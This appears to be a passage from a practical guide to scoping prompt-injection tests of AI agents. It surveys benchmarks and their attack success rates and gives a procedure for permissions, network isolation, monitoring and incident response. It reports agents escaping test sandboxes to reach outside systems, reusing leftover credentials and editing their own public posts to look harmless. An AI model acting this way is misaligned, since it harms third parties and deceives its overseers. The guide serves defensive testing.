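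The first version had 97 ordinary tasks, such as booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 test cases, including 240 from the office environment, which had 40 tasks and 6 goals. Program code decides whether an attack worked by checking, for example, whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool it too. Their attacks succeeded in fewer than 25 percent of cases against the best agents of the time, and in 8 percent once they added a detector.

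Those rates are out of date, but researchers still use the environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of task and attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to test 13 models, all reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. A simulated test can therefore still involve the model's developer and a go-between, which puts the tester close to the position of someone probing a chatbot.

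Simulation also allows testing on a scale that would not be feasible with live accounts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents were built on 22 models and tested in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent.

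In one scenario, an agent guarded the medical records of 100 patients, a test nobody could responsibly run with real records. The competition also produced about 300 times as many attempts as the number of emails that got Irarrázaval's account suspended, without burdening a mail host. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it, so they had little basis to object to attacks on their own models. The organizers planned to rank models on a private leaderboard, partly to limit misuse of the winning attacks.

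A simulated tool does only what its programmer thought of. AgentDojo's travel agency has no advertisements, expired logins or confusing buttons, any of which might stop a real attack or make one easier. Simulated tools are good for testing whether a model will follow a planted instruction, but less useful for testing whether the attack would work on a finished product.

### Copies of real websites

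*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working websites that the researchers ran themselves. They used their own copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and of a forum resembling Reddit, and filled both with pages taken from the original sites. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user can do, such as posting a comment. The tests combined 21 attacker goals with two user tasks for each site and two ways of presenting the planted instruction, for a total of 84 according to *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025).

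The planted instructions often diverted agents from their users' tasks, but the agents rarely achieved the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues attribute this to the agents' limited ability rather than to good security. Agents have become much more capable since then, so a hijacked agent today is more likely to achieve that goal.

The attacker goals included deleting a project, insulting another user and sending someone a scam message. On the live sites, each of these would have affected a real person or broken the site's rules. On the copies, the worst result was a damaged database that the researchers could restore, and no attack accessed GitLab's or Reddit's computers. Copying pages can raise smaller legal problems, because the pages contain real people's posts and a site's terms may forbid copying. A tester can avoid these problems by writing the pages herself, though her pages will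 probably look less natural.

Two websites are also a small sample of the web, as *ceLLMate* (2025) points out. It adds that WASP's fixed attacks are too weak to test a good defense. Its researchers used the GitLab copy but replaced the agent with 12 scripts, one for each attacker goal on that site, as though an attacker had already taken full control. This is a very cautious way to test a defense because a script can't stray to another website, but it doesn't show whether a model would have obeyed the attacker.

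### Real operating systems on dedicated machines

The most realistic of these experiments give the agent a real computer to use. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, in 576 attack cases spanning 11 scenarios and 80 user tasks. The agent has 40 tools, but its email and websites are imitations running on the same computer. Two small programs collect any messages or web requests that a successful attack would have sent to the attacker. The attacks succeeded in 32.12 percent of cases against Qwen3.5-Plus, the most vulnerable of the four models tested, and in 17.19 percent against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant.

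Rong and colleagues also ran 24 cases on machines rented from Amazon's cloud, in which the agent operated a Linux desktop by looking at the screen and clicking. The attacks worked in 16 of the 24 cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and in 4 against Claude Sonnet 5.5, but 24 cases are too few for precise comparisons. The researchers say they attacked only authorized, isolated environments and confined all targets to "dedicated testing instances rather than production systems".

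*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 cases from the same public benchmark. The agents read a local forum and worked in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that the tester can reset after each run. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed its user's task. With up to ten tries per case, the attacks succeeded in 54 percent of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 24 percent against Opus 4.8 and 28 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The benchmark's own fixed instruction succeeded in 16, 4 and 0 percent, respectively.

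Some of these agents actually deleted files and changed permissions. On a hotel's server, that could have been damage under the CFAA, but on a disposable machine it harmed nobody. Xiong and colleagues encourage others to use their method only in controlled, authorized tests. They also acknowledge that publishing the method could help attackers, and a sandbox can't prevent that.

More realistic tests take longer and cost more. In Rong and colleagues' experiments, a desktop case took about 52 minutes and cost between $0.92 and $4.42, while a case using only tools took under two minutes and cost about ten cents. Realism can also involve outside companies in the test again. Amazon owns the rented machines, and a real operating system normally tries to download updates. In the examples Xiong and colleagues illustrate, the user asks the agent to set up a browser extension, which ordinarily means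 downloading code from a public repository. A tester has to supply her own copy of that code or treat the repository as another outside system.

Even these experiments differ from real attacks, because the attacker in them can study the agent's responses and try again. When Rong and colleagues reused their strategies without that feedback and against randomly chosen user tasks, the success rate fell to 2.78 percent. The higher rates are better read as what a persistent, well-informed attacker might achieve.

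### Listing systems and owners

Testers can derive a working procedure from these experiments, the 2026 incident reports and law firms' advice to clients. The procedure summarizes good practice and is not legal advice. No statute makes following it a defense, but doing so should make most of the claims described so far harder to bring.

The first step is to list every system the agent can reach, based on its tools rather than its task. Even if the task is only to summarize new mail, a mail tool can write to any address and a browser can open any public site. The list should include easily overlooked systems, such as login services, connectors, software updates and servers that supply images for emails. One way to build the list is to run a harmless task in the test environment, with no planted instruction, and record every address the machine contacts.

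Testers should take particular care with systems that carry traffic for other systems. OpenAI's agents escaped through a server they had permission to use for installing software. A tester who lists such a server should also list what it can connect to.

The second step is to name the owner of each system, meaning the person or company with the power to permit the test. A rented machine has two entries, because the tester controls what runs on it while the hosting company owns the hardware. The owners of data should be named too, because the tester may own a mailbox that contains hundreds of other people's messages. If nobody can work out who owns a system, the agent shouldn't be able to reach it.

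### Getting permission or building a replacement

For each system someone else owns, the tester either gets the owner's written permission or replaces the system with one of her own. After *Sullivan*, she must have permission before the test begins. The permission letter should name the accounts, the dates, the actions the agent may take, the number of messages and a person to call if something goes wrong. A developer's safe harbor can give permission only for the developer's own systems.

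Customers of hosting companies tend to forget that these companies are third parties. Before renting a machine for an attack test, the tester should read the provider's acceptable-use terms and any rules on security testing. She needs to know whether the provider allows attacks between machines she rents, whether it wants notice, and what it forbids outright, such as flooding a network. She should also check whether it permits pages that imitate a well-known site, because an automated system may mistake a test page for fraud. If the rules don't mention AI agents, she should email the provider and wait for an answer before testing.

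Misunderstandings can also arise when an outside firm builds the test environment, as Anthropic found with Irregular. The scope should name one person responsible for checking the internet connection, whoever built the environment.

The accounts should be new ones that the tester uses for nothing else. They should have no address book, saved passwords or payment card, and every message in them should be invented. Some credentials can remain after a test ends. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out in an August 2026 client alert that several of AISI's agents reused credentials that earlier agents had left behind. Resetting the environment and replacing its passwords after every run prevents this.

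Invented names can cause trouble if they turn out to be real, as when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with a fictional target. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, including .test and .example, under which nobody can register an ordinary website. A mock hotel's .test address can't lead an agent to a real hotel with the same name.

### Limiting where the agent can go

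The agent's network connection should block all traffic except to the addresses on the list. Telling the agent to stay within the list is a much weaker safeguard, and telling it that it is offline, as Anthropic told Claude, may be worse than saying nothing. The block should be on equipment that the agent can't control, because an agent that gains administrator rights on its own machine could remove a block set there.

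The tester then has to check the network block without relying on the agent. Before each run, she can try to reach several unlisted addresses from the test machine, by domain name and by IP address, and confirm that every attempt fails. She should also try to reach outside addresses through the services she has allowed. Repeating these checks after any change to the environment takes a few minutes and would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

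An agent may leave its assigned area even when it resists an attack. Rong and colleagues confined an agent to a single folder and planted an instruction to upload files to a suspicious service. The agent refused, but first it checked the computer's network connections, its running programs and the service's source code, all outside the folder. A similarly careful agent might open a suspicious link to see whether it was genuine. Planted instructions should therefore never contain a real third party's address, even if the tester expects the agent to ignore them.

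Testers have to keep planted instructions where other people's agents won't read them, which rules out public forums, product reviews and shared code repositories. They can host the web pages on the test machine or behind a password, and should send emails only to accounts they control. They should delete the pages and messages when the test ends.

### Stopping the test and watching it

The tester should decide in advance what will end a run. Sensible stop conditions include any attempt to contact an unlisted address, any password or personal detail she didn't invent, any account the agent creates, and a practice target that stops responding. An unresponsive target matters because, in several of the 2026 incidents, agents went looking elsewhere when they couldn't finish their task. The agent should also have a way to report that a task is broken and end it.

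The person monitoring the test needs the authority to stop it without asking anyone. If OpenAI had had a written rule that any alarm ends the run, its on-call staff would not have had to make a judgment call on June 27.

Live monitoring works best when it covers both network traffic and what the agent writes. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of an alert about Tor traffic, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Ordinary web traffic to a third party's site didn't stand out because AISI had allowed its agents to use the open internet.

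A short list of permitted addresses makes monitoring much easier. When Anthropic searched its old logs, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. A small test with six permitted addresses can apply the same idea while the agent is running. A request to any other address is enough reason to stop the test, and there should be hardly any false alarms.

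### When the agent reaches someone anyway

A tester whose agent contacts an outside system should first cut the connection and stop any similar runs. Anthropic began its review on a Thursday, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by Friday. It notified its testing partner and the three affected organizations on Monday. A tester with only one agent and one set of logs to review should be able to respond faster.

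The tester should not go back into the affected system to see what happened. The agent's access may have been accidental, but if she uses the agent's login to look around, or even to repair the damage, she is intentionally accessing the system herself. The system's owner should investigate instead.

The logs are the best evidence of what the agent did, but they may also contain the other party's data, since an agent's transcript usually includes the text of every page it opened. Deleting the logs would protect that data but could look like hiding evidence, and courts can punish people who destroy records when they should expect a lawsuit. Reading the logs out of curiosity would add to the intrusion.

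A reasonable compromise is for the tester to make one sealed copy, limit access to a named person, and look only at what she needs to identify the owner and describe the contact. Other copies, such as files the agent downloaded, should go into the same sealed store so that nobody uses them. She can then ask the owner whether to return or delete the data, and ask a lawyer when she may do so. Anthropic's rules for outside testers forbid keeping any data from its systems, so she should also tell the developer if its systems were involved.

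The tester should promptly send the owner a notice giving the times of the contact, the network addresses and accounts the agent used, the actions it took and any passwords it may have seen. The notice should go to the owner's security contact if there is one. The tester should avoid promising that nothing was harmed, because she may not know. If the agent acted through a platform such as GitHub, the tester should notify the platform too. Lowenstein Sandler describes how AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agent had left on the platform and notify the users it had affected. A lawyer can advise on whether data-breach laws require further notices.

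### Records, including decisions to remove safeguards

Lowenstein Sandler suggests that a company choose one important task an agent performs and try to reconstruct it from records alone. The records should show the agent's instructions and limits, the model and credentials it used, the outside systems and people it contacted, and the actions that needed approval. The company should also find out which records someone could edit and which would still exist after 90 days. A tester can do this with a practice run before planting any instructions.

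The agent should not be able to change the logs. Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI's agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless after a person challenged its code. If the only record of the test had been on a machine the agent controlled, the tester might never have learned what the agent did.

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, advises companies to retain test authorizations, prompts, approvals and activity logs, and to rehearse their response to an agent that exceeds its authority. It also warns that disabling safety controls or ignoring warnings could affect whether a court finds the knowledge or intent that the CFAA requires. Anthropic and AISI switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do. That can be a good reason, but a company that has to explain it in court will want a record of it written before the test.

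The record should show which safeguards were off, who approved turning them off, why the test required it and what protected outsiders during that time. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic and its customers, but not the companies that the agents could reach over the internet. A written comparison of the safeguards removed and the protections added might have revealed that gap.

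Such a record can also help a plaintiff, since it proves that the tester knew the test was dangerous. She is still usually better off with the record, because in California she can't argue that the AI acted autonomously, and her remaining arguments about what she could have foreseen depend on evidence. Many prompt-injection tests avoid the problem because they measure how a product behaves as sold, with its safeguards on.

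### A scope for the email assistant

The tester in the email example could run nearly all of her experiment on her own computer. She would send requests to the same model through the developer's programming interface instead of using the finished assistant, and connect the model to a mail tool and browser that she runs herself. The table shows the resulting scope.

| System or data | Owner in the original test | What she uses now | Permission she still needs | What the agent may do |
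|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and its servers | The developer | The same live service | The developer's, in writing or through testing rules that cover injection | Read the test content and choose actions |
| Mail server | The mail host | A mail server on her own computer | None | Read, forward and delete test mail |
| Connector | The tool supplier | A copy installed on her own computer | The supplier's, if its license restricts testing | Pass requests to her mail server |
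| Client's message | The client | An invented message from an invented client | None | Read and forward it |
| Outside address | Another mail host | A second account on her mail server | None | Send the forwarded message there |
| Hotel website | The hotel | A mock booking site ending in .test | None | View and cancel one invented booking |
| Computer running the agent | The tester | A virtual machine with no saved logins | None on her own computer; the hosting company's if she rents one | Run the mail tool and browser |
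| Every other address | Strangers | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing; an attempt ends the run |

Her firewall now needs to allow only one outside connection, to the developer's servers. The hotel and the mail host have nothing to investigate, so they have no loss to claim. There is no client whose privacy she could invade. If the injection works, the "client's" message moves from one account to another on her own machine, and the logs show how it happened.

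She also learns less about the commercial assistant, because the finished product may have its own instructions, filters and confirmation screens that her homemade version lacks. The product's servers probably can't reach a mail server on her laptop, so to test the product itself, she would have to open two new accounts with a commercial mail host and put the mock hotel on the internet behind a password, at an address she has registered.

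In that second test, the mail host and the hotel site's hosting company go back on the list of third parties. She should ask both for permission and limit the number of emails, because Google's concern in Irarrázaval's case was volume. If the mail host doesn't reply, the cautious choice is to stay with the first version. If she goes ahead anyway, a computer-access claim would be weak because she is sending a few messages between her own accounts. The host could still suspend the accounts or say that she broke its terms.

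### Shared services, missing test versions and the open web

Shared cloud services are difficult to replace because the service is often part of what the tester wants to study. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks that an agent sees on its screen, depended on such services even though it ran one agent in an isolated compartment on a local machine. It put 306 test pages on a hosting service and gave a browser agent a real Google Drive account created for it.

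A dedicated Drive account with invented files is a sensible compromise. The tester has a valid login and owns everything the agent is supposed to open, so after *Van Buren* a CFAA claim over reading those files would be hard to make. The greater danger is that the agent shares a file with a stranger or accepts an invitation to someone else's folder. Turning off outside sharing, where the service allows it, reduces that danger. Test pages on a hosting service should be behind a password, particularly if they imitate trusted sites, because another person's agent might otherwise open one.

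Some live tools have no test version. A restaurant-booking service, for example, might offer only its real system, where a false reservation takes a table from a customer. The best solution is to ask the supplier for a test account. If the supplier refuses, the tester can build a simulated version from its public documentation, or let the agent prepare the booking and block the final request before it leaves her machine. She can then count how often the agent tried to make the false booking.

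In WASP, agents often started on the attacker's goal but failed to complete it, so counting attempts can make an attack look more effective than it is. A simulated service also can't show whether the real one would have noticed something odd and rejected the booking. Only the supplier can permit a test of that, but without one, it is still fair to report that the agent attempted the booking.

Findings that appear only on the open web are the hardest to reproduce. A planted instruction might work because of the advertisement beside it, or fail because a forum's moderators remove it within minutes. If the page already exists, the tester can often save a copy, subject to the site's rules on copying, and replay it to her agent in a sandbox. She could also have an agent read public pages to see what instructions other people have planted, as long as it has no logins and no tools for sending or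 changing anything. Under *hiQ*, reading public pages carries little CFAA risk, and an agent without those tools can do little harm if it obeys what it reads.

A researcher might want to measure how many strangers' agents would obey a new instruction on a public forum. The forum's owner could agree to the post, but nobody could list all the agents that might read it and ask their owners for permission. The researcher could instead recruit volunteers, give each of them a dedicated account with invented mail, and post the instruction on a private copy of the forum. The volunteers would know they were in a test and might behave differently, so the result would only approximate what happens on the open web.
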